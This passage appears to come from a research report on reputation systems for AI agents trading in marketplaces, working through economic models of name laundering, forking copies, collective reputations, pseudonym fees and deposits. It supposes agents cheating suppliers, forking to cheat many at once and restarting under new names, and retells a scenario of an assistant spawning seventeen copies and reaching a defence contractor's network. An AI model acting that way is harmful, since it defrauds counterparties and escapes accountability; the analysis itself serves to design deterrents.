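Most commonly, an agent's configuration changes while its name stays the same. The bicycle maker's account keeps its 400 payments after the company replaces a careful model with a cheap one. Model providers also routinely update their models without notice, and current standards do little to reveal such changes. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different companies find and contact each other, relies on operators' own descriptions of their agents and deliberately hides how the agents work. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, ties a record to a wallet address, but an operator can replace everything that runs behind that address.

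Customers can allow for such changes if they know roughly how often they happen. *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market in which there is always a small chance that a firm has been replaced by another without customers noticing. Older evidence should then count for less. If a configuration has a 5 percent chance of changing each week, there is about a 49 percent chance that a payment from 14 weeks ago reflects the current one (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

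This is a reason to let evidence expire quickly, although doing so also helps cheats recover, as with Cairn's scores. A marketplace could avoid the conflict by keeping one record of the configuration's competence, which fades quickly, and another of the principal's honesty, which fades slowly.

Changing an agent's configuration weakens its record as a predictor more than as a deterrent. If the cheap model fails to pay, the account still loses its good record and the bicycle maker still loses business, so the maker has a reason to test the model first.

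Dropping a bad name is worse for deterrence. Suppose the account has cheated three suppliers and the marketplace has flagged it. The bicycle maker closes the account and opens another that evening with the same configuration, so the same behaviour continues without the record. Hu and colleagues call this clean-slate laundering, and an older term is whitewashing. How much the bicycle maker loses by it depends on how suppliers treat newcomers.

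The remaining method, fork laundering, exploits another agent's good reputation. An outsider sends a trusted purchasing agent many queries, trains a model to imitate its answers, changes how the imitation handles refunds, and offers it to customers as an equivalent. Hu and colleagues argue that the copy gains credibility from its resemblance to the original. But a supplier who checks names would still treat the copy as a stranger, because it has no record of its own. The danger is greater when someone copies the agent's stored state along with its login details, because the marketplace will then show the original's record for both.

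### Buying a good name

Suppose the bicycle maker goes out of business and sells its account to a stranger. Suppliers see the same name and the same 400 payments.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, in a market where customers can't see when a name is sold. Names always trade in this model, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The intuition is that if only good firms bought them, customers would fully trust whoever held one, so bad firms would want to buy them too.

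In the payoff table, an honest trader earns 1 per round. A trader who buys a good name at price p, cheats once and discards the name earns 2 − p, and can repeat this in the next round. This earns more than honest trading whenever a good name costs less than 1. Automation could lower the price, since an agent can build a record within hours from many small deals, a tactic Hu and colleagues call speed washing.

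A market in names can also help by giving the retiring shopkeeper a reason to be honest in his last sale. If he can sell the shop's name, as retiring sellers can in a later model by Tadelis (2001), a clean record is worth money to him. Cheating gains him 1, so he stays honest if the complaint would reach the ledger before he sells the name and lower its price by more than 1.

Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, are less favourable to trade in names. In their model, firms receive the full value of their reputations when they sell their names, but earn smaller premiums for good performance before then. If people value earlier income more, everyone is worse off than without trade in names. An AI agent's name is also easier to sell than a shop, because whoever has the password or signing key controls the name.

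### The arithmetic of forks

Forks cause problems even if nobody alters the configuration or sells the name. Suppose an account's good record is worth 10 in future business, and cheating on one deal earns 2 more than dealing honestly. An operator with a single agent keeps it honest, because cheating would gain 2 and lose 10.

Now suppose the operator makes n copies, and each shows the record to a different supplier before any complaint reaches the log. If they all cheat, the operator gains 2n but loses the record, worth 10, only once. The operator therefore comes out ahead when n > 5. Six copies bring a net gain of 2, and a hundred bring 190. With the smaller gain of 1 from the payoff table, the operator would need more than ten copies.

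The operator is in effect pledging the same collateral to many lenders at once. A marketplace can prevent this by limiting how many deals an account can have open before earlier results arrive. With four deals open, cheating on all of them brings in 8 but still costs 10.

The result also depends on who bears the penalty and who cares about it.

| Situation | Gain against loss | Cheating pays when |
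|---|---|---|
| The copies share goals or an operator, and lose one record between them | 2n against 10 | n > 5 |
| Every copy inherits the penalty and loses future business worth 10 | 2n against 10n | Never |
| Every copy inherits the penalty, but only m of them had future business | 2n against 10m | n > 5m |
| Only the original loses business, and the fork gives that no weight | 2 against 0 | Always |
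| The copies serve n principals, whom suppliers judge by the group's average conduct | 2 against about 10/n for each principal | n > 5 |

Making every copy inherit the penalty works only if the copies had future business to lose. An operator can create a hundred copies for a single afternoon's fraud. If only ten of them would have had any later business, the operator gains 200 by cheating and loses 100.

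Whether copies share goals determines whom a penalty has to reach. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a place where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court must punish Betty alone. If each twin is content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and transfer her property to Betty before anyone can seize it, so the court must punish both twins to deter them.

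Exact copies of an agent will not necessarily cooperate as the twins do. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between an agent that wants its users to be helped and an agent that wants to help them itself. Copies of the first can share a bank account, but copies of the second will compete for the money, and each may be willing to ruin the others' records.

When the copies serve different principals, each principal keeps the whole gain from cheating and bears only a fraction of the damage. Once n exceeds 5, each does better by cheating, whatever the others do. But if all of them cheat, each gains 2 and loses 10, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma over a reputation that none of them controls.

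### A reputation shared by strangers

Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) shows how such a group can still stay honest. In the model, buyers have partial information about each member's conduct and use the group's conduct to fill the gaps. The information must be partial because no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation if buyers knew nothing about individuals, and that reputation would be irrelevant if they knew everything.

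Tirole assumes that some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents run on the same weights for different principals, and that 200 always pay their suppliers, 200 never do and 600 are opportunists. Each agent has an 80 percent chance of staying for another round, and a similar newcomer replaces each one that leaves. Suppliers find out about an agent's past cheating 70 percent of the time. A supplier gains 1 from an honest agent, loses 1 to a cheat and gets 0 if she doesn't deal, so she deals with an agent with no known cheating if more than half of such agents are honest.

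If the opportunists are honest, there are 800 honest agents. About 88 of the 200 cheats (a share of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44) also look clean, because they are new or the supplier hasn't heard about them. About 90 percent of clean-looking agents are then honest, so the supplier deals with them. The opportunists have a reason to stay honest, because δq = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is above the threshold of 1/2.

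If the opportunists cheat, there are only 200 honest agents, and 352 of the 800 cheats look clean. Only 36 percent of clean-looking agents are honest, so the supplier refuses them all. Opportunists then gain nothing from a clean record and have no reason to keep one. The same weights, principals and suppliers can therefore produce either a good or a bad reputation, and each sustains itself.

A bad group reputation can also last a long time. Tirole considers a single round in which the temptation is so great that all the opportunists cheat. They keep cheating afterwards because their records are already spoiled. Buyers can't tell how new a member is, so they also suspect newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If the suspicion lasts long enough, cheating becomes the newcomers' best choice too, and the group stays dishonest after all the original offenders have left. In Tirole's example, a one-round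 crackdown may have no lasting effect.

He also applies the model to a firm with a reputation for poor quality, and finds that dismissing the entire workforce may be its only chance to recover. This is expensive for a car maker, but a model developer can do something similar by withdrawing one version of its weights and releasing another. This works only if buyers can check which version an agent runs, and if the old weights caused the cheating. If the principals' prompts caused it, the new version will soon have the same reputation.

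Someone inside the group can also discipline its members. Tirole points out that car buyers don't know who assembled their car, but the manufacturer does and can dismiss careless workers. A developer or marketplace that can see individual accounts could close the ones that cheat. *Sustaining Group Reputation*, a laboratory experiment, studies two tools that only groups have, sharing information and punishing their own members. Principals who rent the same model have neither, since they don't know each other and can't expel anyone. They depend on the developer, which will act only if the model's reputation is worth more to it than the cheats' subscriptions.

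### The comparison with divided minds

Hu and colleagues compare rating an AI agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, in which someone has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. The score is attached to the person's name, but the personality that runs up a debt may not be the one that repaid the previous debt. For over a century, courts have gone back and forth between holding each personality responsible for its own acts, treating the personalities as symptoms rather than agents, and holding the body responsible. Hu and colleagues conclude that the problem is harder for AI agents, which don't even share a body.

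The comparison fits in one respect, because a single name can cover several patterns of conduct, and promises made under one may be unknown under another. But criminal courts ask whether a defendant deserves punishment, which is hard to answer if the personality that committed the offence isn't the one that will serve the sentence. A lender, by contrast, asks how often the debts on an account get paid. If one personality pays and another doesn't, the score will fall somewhere in between and be a rough but usable guide as long as the mixture stays about the same.

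A patient also doesn't choose which personality appears, whereas an operator does choose an agent's configuration. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the divisions in an agent are engineered and think this makes the case harder. For a supplier it may make the case easier, because somebody can be held responsible for the choice. The bicycle maker that changes its model is more like a firm that changes its staff than like a patient.

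### Counting agents in law

Arbel and colleagues begin with a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

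The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which connects each act to a human who may be liable for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can influence the systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues think both are necessary, because the human may be abroad, have no money, or have taken reasonable care but been unable to foresee what the agent did.

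Thick identification is difficult because agents work in swarms, cooperate across companies, change part by part, appear and vanish quickly, and branch into copies. Observers can also only infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

The proposed solution avoids having to count by creating a new kind of legal company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its owners. It would act through a cryptographic key, whose holder could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with these permissions as the A-corp's own act, even if a rogue helper did it.

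The AI system with the main key would then have a strong reason to share it only with systems that have the same goals. A system told to book a flight to Istanbul wouldn't give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, since the copy might spend the money first. A-corps that share control carelessly would run out of assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving ones to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which the law can deter without knowing how many instances they contain.

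A-corps are attractive for reputation because the record, the money and the authority to act would all belong to the same entity. Public registration would also expose changes of ownership, which customers can't see in Tadelis's model. It would not expose a change of management, because the owner could replace the AI system that holds the key while the A-corp kept its name and record, and an A-corp with coherent goals can still be dishonest.

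The problem of forks would return in another form under limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour, because owners normally lose no more than they have invested. If an A-corp's assets and future business are worth 10 in total, six simultaneous frauds that gain 2 each are still profitable, provided the owners can take the money out in time. To prevent this, Arbel and colleagues rely on existing law, under which courts can make owners pay personally if they gave a company too little capital or used it to conceal fraud. The penalty then falls on a person, who can't be copied and finds it much harder to start again under a new name.

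## Cooperation among strangers with no names or disposable names

A record of past behaviour can be attached to an account, a key or a registered company. Economists have also studied communities that have none of these. In some models, players can't recognise anyone they meet, and cooperation is possible but very fragile. In others, players have names but can drop them freely, as AI agents on an open network usually can. Cooperation survives surprisingly well in these models, but newcomers are worse off for it.

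### How a single defection spreads

Suppose the ledger at the town gate disappears and everyone wears a mask. Each round, the townspeople pair off at random and play the prisoner's dilemma from the payoff table. They see only what happens in their own pair. Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that such a community can still cooperate.

The method is contagion, which Pei (2023) describes in *Lecture 16*. Everyone starts by cooperating. After a match in which either side defects, both players defect against all later partners. The number of defectors then roughly doubles each round until nobody cooperates. The players can't identify the original cheat, so they punish everyone, including the cheat.

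In a town of four people with an 80 percent chance of another round, honesty is worth 5 as before. A cheat gets 2 at once. In the next round he has one chance in three of meeting his victim, who defects, so he gets 0 while the other two carry on cooperating. Otherwise he gets 2 from a fresh victim while the first victim defects against the fourth person. Everyone has then seen a defection and he gets nothing more. If x is what he expects from the second round onwards, then

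x = (1/3)δx + (2/3) × 2, so x = 4/(3 − δ).

At δ = 0.8 this is about 1.82, and cheating is worth 2 + 0.8 × 1.82, or about 3.45. Honesty does better when δ is at least 0.69. The threshold was 0.5 with a public ledger, so in a very small town the masks raise it only moderately.

In a town of a thousand people, defection takes about ten rounds to spread to most of them, and until then the cheat mostly meets cooperators. At δ = 0.8, his expected payoff is about 8.7 from cheating and 5 from honesty. Honesty has the higher expected payoff only when δ reaches about 0.93.

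The threat also has to be credible, and a victim may not want to carry it out. Suppose someone in a large town of very patient people was cheated yesterday, and only she and the cheat have seen a defection so far. If she defects today, four people will be defecting tomorrow instead of three, which brings the general collapse forward by about 0.4 of a round. A defector earns 2 in a round against a cooperator, so she loses about 0.8 from the earlier collapse, less than the 1 she gains by defecting today. But if a lone defector earned only 1.5, the loss would be about 0.6 and the gain 0.5, so she would do better to go on cooperating, and the threat would deter cheats less.

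Kandori dealt with the problem by assuming that players lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, so victims want to stop. As Pei points out, this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows. Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, a random draw that everyone can see, such as a lottery number, decides whether the whole town goes back to cooperating. The possibility of this amnesty makes a collapse in cooperation less harmful, so victims have less reason to delay it. Ellison sets the probability of amnesty so that a player is indifferent between cheating and cooperating while everybody else is still cooperating. A victim then prefers to defect, because one more defector does less damage when others are already defecting. In the town of four at δ = 0.8, an amnesty could follow about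 one round in seven before players would gain by cheating.

Sufficiently patient players do not need the lottery. They can divide the rounds into, say, ten separate games, each made up of every tenth round, so that a defection in one game does not affect the other nine.

### Why errors destroy it in a large population

Kandori doubted that many communities work this way, since "a little bit of noise" is enough to end cooperation everywhere. Ellison's amnesty solves this problem for a population of a given size if errors are rare enough, but how rare they must be depends on the size of the population.

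In a population of a million agents, each with one chance in ten thousand of defecting by mistake in any round, about a hundred defect by accident every round. New defections therefore begin to spread as soon as an amnesty ends. The damage to deterrence is worse. An agent that cheats deliberately adds only one more defection, which barely changes how others will treat it later, so it has no reason to hold back.

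The result therefore depends on whether the error rate or the population size goes to its limit first. If the error rate goes to 0 in a population of fixed size, and the population then grows, the average payoff can approach 1. If the population grows first, there are always some errors, and the best possible payoff is 0, however small the error rate then becomes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) attributes the zero result to an earlier paper by Friedman, and argues that letting the population grow first is the right order for the internet, because somebody there is always making a mistake.

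Some agents may defect every time, because they are faulty or because their principals want them to. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that such agents prevent almost all cooperation in a large anonymous population, no matter how patient everyone else is. This holds even if there are few of them, as long as their number is uncertain.

An ordinary player can always imitate a bad actor, and the community then behaves exactly as it would with one more bad actor in it. When nobody knows whether there are 100 or 101, the extra one can't make much difference to how often others cooperate, so the imitator loses little. But he gains in every round by not having to cooperate. He will therefore stick to his ordinary strategy only if it hardly ever involves cooperating. If players knew the exact number of bad actors, they would notice an extra one, and this argument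 would fail.

An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives an upper bound on ordinary players' average payoff. With this report's payoffs, and bad actors who turn up independently of each other, the bound is twice the probability of the most likely number of bad actors. If a large population has one bad actor on average, the bound is about 0.74. If it has a hundred on average, no number has more than a 4 percent chance, and the bound is about 0.08. A million agents of whom one in ten thousand always defects would therefore get almost nothing out of anonymous cooperation.

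One response is to trade in smaller groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky estimate that the best group size is on the order of one divided by the share of bad actors, so if one agent in 500 is bad, groups should have hundreds of members. The members give up whatever they could have gained by trading more widely.

### Names without gossip

Letting players recognise each other helps less than one might hope. In each round, a player who recognises her partners but never talks to them learns only what her current partner just did. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a population of N players, a few bad actors still rule out cooperation if the players' horizon, 1/(1 − δ) rounds, is much shorter than the square root of N. For a million players, that means a horizon much shorter than 1,000 rounds.

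If partners can swap blacklists before they play, news of a cheat spreads much faster, and the horizon only has to be long compared with the logarithm of the population size N, which is about 14 for a million people. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) concludes that restoring cooperation requires explicit communication when people rarely meet the same partner twice. This is a point in favour of ledgers, since one shared record can replace many separate exchanges between partners.

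Announcing names that nobody can verify can also help, at least in theory. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) proves that sufficiently patient anonymous players can cooperate if each announces a name before every transaction. They do this by holding a community responsible for its members' cheating.

A visible record is still of limited use when it can't show whose fault a failure was. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models a setting where two cooperators succeed with probability p, any defection guarantees failure, and later partners see only the successes and failures. An honest player who has bad luck then looks like a cheat. Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that the best arrangement, among those in which partners never settle for an outcome that is worse for both of them, is a tolerant form of contagion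 in which a failure turns a cooperator into a permanent defector only some of the time.

With a temptation of 1, as in the payoff table, any noise makes cooperation impossible in this model. With a temptation of 0.5, the average payoff is at most 0.88 when p is 0.95 and 0.69 when p is 0.9, and drops to 0 once p falls below about 0.89. Players who keep the same partner lose less as noise increases, because their failures don't spread to players outside the pair. So an agent whose deals often go wrong by accident may do better with a few regular partners than with many strangers, even if the strangers can read its record.

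Some experimental evidence suggests that people need to be able to identify each other to cooperate. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five play a video game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. The groups took turns cleaning when players could identify each other and track contributions, but failed to cooperate when players were anonymous. Learning agents behaved the same way once the researchers gave them an aversion to having a worse reputation than their peers. Contagion could in theory work in a group of five, so the failure suggests that people don't readily use it, at least in a short and complicated game.

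### Newcomers who pay their dues

On most online networks, everyone has a name with a public record and can exchange it for a new one with no record. Friedman and Resnick's model, written for chat groups, game servers and auction sites, uses the same payoff table as here.

Players meet at random each round. At the end of the round, a share α of them leave for good, for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. Each player therefore has a 1 − α chance of playing another round, which takes the place of δ. Before each round, any player may take a new name for free. Players see the complete history of their partner's current name, but they can't tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name. Each player also has a small chance ε of doing the opposite of what they intended, and the same chance of losing their name by accident.

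If names were fixed, a mild punishment would be enough to deter cheating. Players would defect for one round against anyone who had just broken the rules, then forgive him. A cheat would gain 1 and, if he was still playing, get −1 instead of 1 in the next round. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2, which is the familiar threshold of δ ≥ 1/2. Errors reduce the average payoff only slightly.

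With free names this punishment fails, because the cheat comes back as a newcomer and everyone trusts him. The alternative is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans with clean records. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability d. A public random signal determines when veterans defect, so everyone can tell these defections from cheating. After one round, the newcomer becomes a veteran. A player who has broken the rules does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

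The dues must be just large enough to make cheating pointless. In a large population without errors, a share α of next round's players will be newcomers. The table compares a player's payoff under his old name with his payoff under a new one, in a round with dues.

| Next partner | Chance | As a veteran | As a newcomer | Loss from the new name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 1 − α | 1 | −1 | 2 |
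| Newcomer | α | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average loss is 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α. The cheat suffers it only if he is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α, and only if veterans are charging dues, which has probability d. Cheating gains him 1 now, so the smallest sufficient dues satisfy

(1 − α)(2 − α)d = 1, that is, d = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Each time a veteran defects against a newcomer, the pair gets 1 in total instead of 2. A randomly chosen player is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability (1 − α)α, and then defects with probability d. The average loss per player is therefore α(1 − α)d, which equals α/(2 − α), and the average payoff is

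1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share leaving each round (α) | Average rounds per player | Chance of dues (d) | Newcomer's first-round payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | More than 1 | – | This rule fails |

In the paper's model, free names make newcomers worse off, but cooperation does not collapse, contrary to a common summary of the paper. At α = 0.1, players still get 95 percent of what they would get under full cooperation. A newcomer's expected payoff in her first round is slightly below zero, compared with 1 if names were fixed. If she stays for the average ten rounds, she recovers about half of that difference through what she gains from later newcomers.

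Friedman and Resnick found such customs already in use. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send his card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

Suspicion can also harm people the model leaves out. A newspaper story retold in the paper describes an online group for parents of premature babies, which discovered that a member claiming to be a 15-year-old girl was a fraud. Many parents stopped posting, the group began checking that members really had premature babies, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers. A parent who leaves at that point never becomes a veteran and so gets nothing in return for having faced suspicion.

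### Why no other arrangement does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium gives an appreciably higher average payoff than penalizing all newcomers when the population is large and errors are rare but still happen every round. The penalty seems unfair to real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong.

The proof has two main ideas. Veterans must on average expect more from the future than newcomers do, or somebody would cheat and start again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because half of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Customs in which two newcomers defect against each other, or begin with tiny deals until they trust each other, also discourage starting again. They look gentler but waste more, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

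If players never made mistakes, charging dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would deter cheating without anyone ever paying. But with a thousand players and a 1 percent error rate, the probability of a round without errors is about one in 23,000, so newcomers would almost always pay. Rules based on the number of defections face the same problem that made contagion fail, because one extra defection is hard to detect among the accidental ones.

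The result assumes an accurate public history and doesn't cover α of 0.3 or more. It also leaves out markets where a good record attracts extra business that the record's owner can then steal. But the limit on cooperation doesn't seem unique to name changes. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) also rules out full cooperation among anonymous players who have some influence over their own records, however long they expect to live.

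### What leaving means for an AI agent

Friedman and Resnick were thinking of people, and α was the chance that a person would lose interest in a chat group. Applying the model to AI agents requires deciding what counts as a player. If each instance is a player, an instance that ends after handling one invoice has no next round, so α is 1. But if the player is the bicycle maker's account, α may be about 0.01, because the account could go through a hundred deals before the company closes it.

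The account is the better choice because the bicycle maker cares about the later deals, whichever instance handles them. The shopkeeper's amnesia was harmless for the same reason.

Suppose the marketplace instead issues a new name for each conversation and discards it afterwards. The bicycle maker may trade there every day for years, but each name lasts for a single deal, so α is 1 from its partners' point of view. The heaviest possible dues reduce a cheat's payoff by (1 − α)(2 − α), which falls to zero as α approaches 1. Nobody becomes a veteran, and every agent meets only newcomers, whom it can cheat without consequence. One round of dues is already too little to deter cheating once α exceeds about 0.38, when a name lasts for fewer than 2.6 deals on average.

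So a marketplace that wants honest trade should care more about how long names last than about how long instances do.

Dues are harder to set for AI agents because an agent that can fork can cheat in many deals at once. Cheating in five deals gains 5, while the next name requires less than 2 in dues, so the dues would have to grow with the number of deals a name may have open. Dues for agents also need to be in money or lost business. Friedman and Resnick mention slow registration as a form of dues, which works on people because it wastes their time, but a program can fill in forms all night at almost no cost to its principal.

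### Charging for names

The simplest remedy is to charge the dues explicitly, as a fee for every new name. Others can then trust newcomers from the start, because anyone who cheats and returns under a new name has to pay again. With α = 0.1, the fee F must satisfy 0.9F ≥ 1, so about 1.11 is enough.

If the marketplace shares entry fees equally among all participants, a typical player gets back what she paid over time. But people who expect to stay only briefly won't recover their fee, and others may stay just to collect a share. The marketplace can avoid the second problem by keeping the money or giving it to charity, but then participants don't get their fees back.

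Charging a real fee keeps some people out. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α = 0.1 in which money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. To deter the rich, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01F ≥ 1, so it has to be at least 111. No poor player would pay that, because a lifetime of full cooperation is worth 10. If the marketplace lowers the fee to 10 so the poor can join, a rich player gains 1 by cheating and expects to lose 0.09. The best compromise will often exclude some honest traders and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

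A fee can also deter curious people who don't yet know whether the place is worth joining. For AI agents, the rich player would be an operator with a large budget, and the excluded ones would include hobbyists and small firms trying out their first agent. Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond, which a trader forfeits for bad behaviour. Honest traders keep their money, but an authority has to decide who has misbehaved.

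### One name for life

Their preferred remedy is an intermediary that gives each person at most one special pseudonym for a given "arena", such as an auction site or a family of support groups. The pseudonym doesn't reveal who the person is, and the intermediary will never replace it. People may still use ordinary names, but everyone defects against those, so honest traders have good reason to get the special kind. Anyone who uses one has in effect promised not to start over, so the mild punishment that works for fixed names works here too. This restores full cooperation, apart from errors, at almost no cost to honest people and without excluding the poor.

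The intermediary must know who has already received a pseudonym without learning which one they received. Blind signatures make this possible using pairs of cryptographic keys. The owner of a pair signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys. The public key will be her pseudonym.
2. She disguises this public key by multiplying it by a random number that only she knows.
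3. She signs the request with a different private key, which belongs to her real identity, and sends it to the intermediary.
4. The intermediary checks her signature and confirms that she has never had a pseudonym in this arena. It then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
5. She removes the random number. The intermediary's signature remains valid on the undisguised key, which gives her a certificate.
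6. She trades under the new key, shows the certificate to her partners and signs her messages with the new private key. Her partners can check both, but nobody can connect them to her real name.

Friedman and Resnick compare a blind signature to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. The signature goes through to the letter, but the signer never sees it. If a new pseudonym appears a minute after someone applied for one, the intermediary can still guess whose it is. Applicants can make this harder by waiting a random length of time before using the pseudonym.

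The scheme has weaknesses that matter more for AI agents than they did for chat groups. It depends on each applicant having only one real identity. An operator can create any number of instances or keys, so the names have to go to principals instead. Current credential systems attempt this in various ways. Somebody can still collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but an operator who runs thousands of agents could afford to pay well for them.

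A name that can't be replaced also makes mistakes harder to escape. When new names are free, a trader whose agent misreads one deadline can pay her dues as a newcomer and start again. With a single name for life, she can recover only if the community forgives her. The punishment in the model lasts only one round, but a real marketplace that kept bad ratings permanently could shut out an honest trader because of a faulty model she has since replaced.

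Someone also has to decide how widely each name is used. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a seller of Beanie Babies, a collectible toy, should have one pseudonym for Beanie Baby auctions, for all of eBay, or for every auction site. Using one pseudonym more widely gives partners more history to judge by and leaves a cheat fewer places to go. It also lets strangers connect activities that people would rather keep apart, such as selling children's toys and selling sex toys. The bicycle maker faces a similar choice. If all its purchasing agents shared one pseudonym, any supplier who can read the log could work out what the company is buying, from whom, and how urgently.

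## Restarting and self-reviewing in markets for AI agents

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player gains 1 by cheating, however good its record is, and nobody can put false entries in the record. Cheating is harder to deter in markets for AI agents. Customers send more work to agents with better records, so a trusted agent can take more money by cheating. An operator that can open any number of accounts can also use some of them to praise the others.

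### When a good record is worth cashing in

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model an agent whose record has a score and a length, each between 0 and 1. These determine v, the amount of business customers send the agent each round. In the paper's simulations, v is the square root of their product. An agent with a score of 0.9 has a v of 0.3 if its record is short (0.1) and 0.9 if it is long (0.9).

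An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. A cheat keeps a share θ of the money it handles, pays a cost k to re-enter the market, and starts again with a poor record. Let v be the amount of business an agent handles in a round, and suppose f is 0.1, θ is 0.6 and k is 0.05. An agent with v = 1 gets 0.55 this round by cheating and 0.1 by staying honest. An agent with v = 0.05 would lose 0.02 by cheating, because what it can steal doesn't cover the cost of restarting. The two choices pay the same at v = 0.1. If agents considered only the current round, customers could trust obscure agents but would have to watch well-known ones, because those handle enough business to make cheating profitable.

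One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. (Blockchain developers call this a stake, though it is money already handed over and not future business.) Let d be the deposit as a share of the business handled, and a the cost per round of tying up one unit of money. Cheating then pays more this round when

(θ − d)v − k > fv − adv.

The smallest deposit that removes the temptation is

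d = (θ − f − k/v)/(1 − a).

With v = 1 and a = 0.05, the required deposit is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. The agent has to lock up nearly half the value of the business it handles, and cheating and honesty then both yield about 0.08. The formula leaves out an honest agent's cost of doing the work well. If that cost is 0.05 a round, the required deposit rises to about 0.53.

### What later rounds change

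Many agents would need a much smaller deposit, because an agent that cheats also gives up later fees. Gatta and colleagues derive explicit conditions for records that change very slowly, so that an agent that restarts stays small almost permanently. An honest agent then earns fv in every round, or fv/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the weight it puts on the next round. An agent that cheats earns θv − k now, and then the fees on the little business a newcomer gets, which the simulations set at 0.01.

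| Business handled (v) | Honest, δ = 0.8 | Cheat and restart, δ = 0.8 | Honest, δ = 0.9 | Cheat and restart, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

At δ = 0.8, honesty is best for agents with v below 0.46 and cheating is best above that. At δ = 0.9, honesty is best for every agent, and its advantage grows with the amount of business. Whether a better record makes cheating more or less tempting depends on whether θ, the amount an agent can steal from one unit of business, is larger than f/(1 − δ), the fees it would earn on that unit over time. Here θ is 0.6, and f/(1 − δ) is 0.5 at δ = 0.8 and 1 at δ = 0.9, so a better record makes cheating more tempting in the first case and less tempting in the second.

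When reputation provides part of the incentive, the deposit can be smaller. For the agent with v = 1 and δ = 0.8, the deposit only has to close the gap between 0.55 and 0.50, and about 0.07 is enough, which is less than a sixth of the deposit given by the one-round formula.

Deposits larger than this have drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents put in less effort as the required deposit rises, because extra business brings them less profit. A deposit can also cost honest agents more than it costs cheats. Each unit of money on deposit costs an honest agent an amount a every round, or a/(1 − δ) in total, while a cheat loses the unit once. If a is greater than 1 − δ, raising the deposit can make cheating relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business. In the slow-changing case, this never leads an honest agent to cheat, provided a stays below the fee f.

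The assumption that a restarted agent stays small matters a great deal, and it fits AI agents poorly. Suppose instead that an agent that cheats gets no business for some number of rounds and then returns to full business (v = 1). At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 1. Cheating whenever business is back to full is worth about 0.97 if the wait is seven rounds and 1.05 if it is six. So even a patient agent should cheat if it can recover its reputation in six rounds, and if it can return immediately, it should cheat every time.

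### Keeping the old name or taking a new one

In this model, an agent that cheats often does better by keeping its name than by taking a new one. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.9 and a record of length 0.9, and each round counts for a tenth of the score. If it steals from its customers and they give it the worst possible rating, its score falls to 0.81 but the length of its record doesn't change, so its business falls only from 0.9 to about 0.85. Under a new name, its business would be 0.01.

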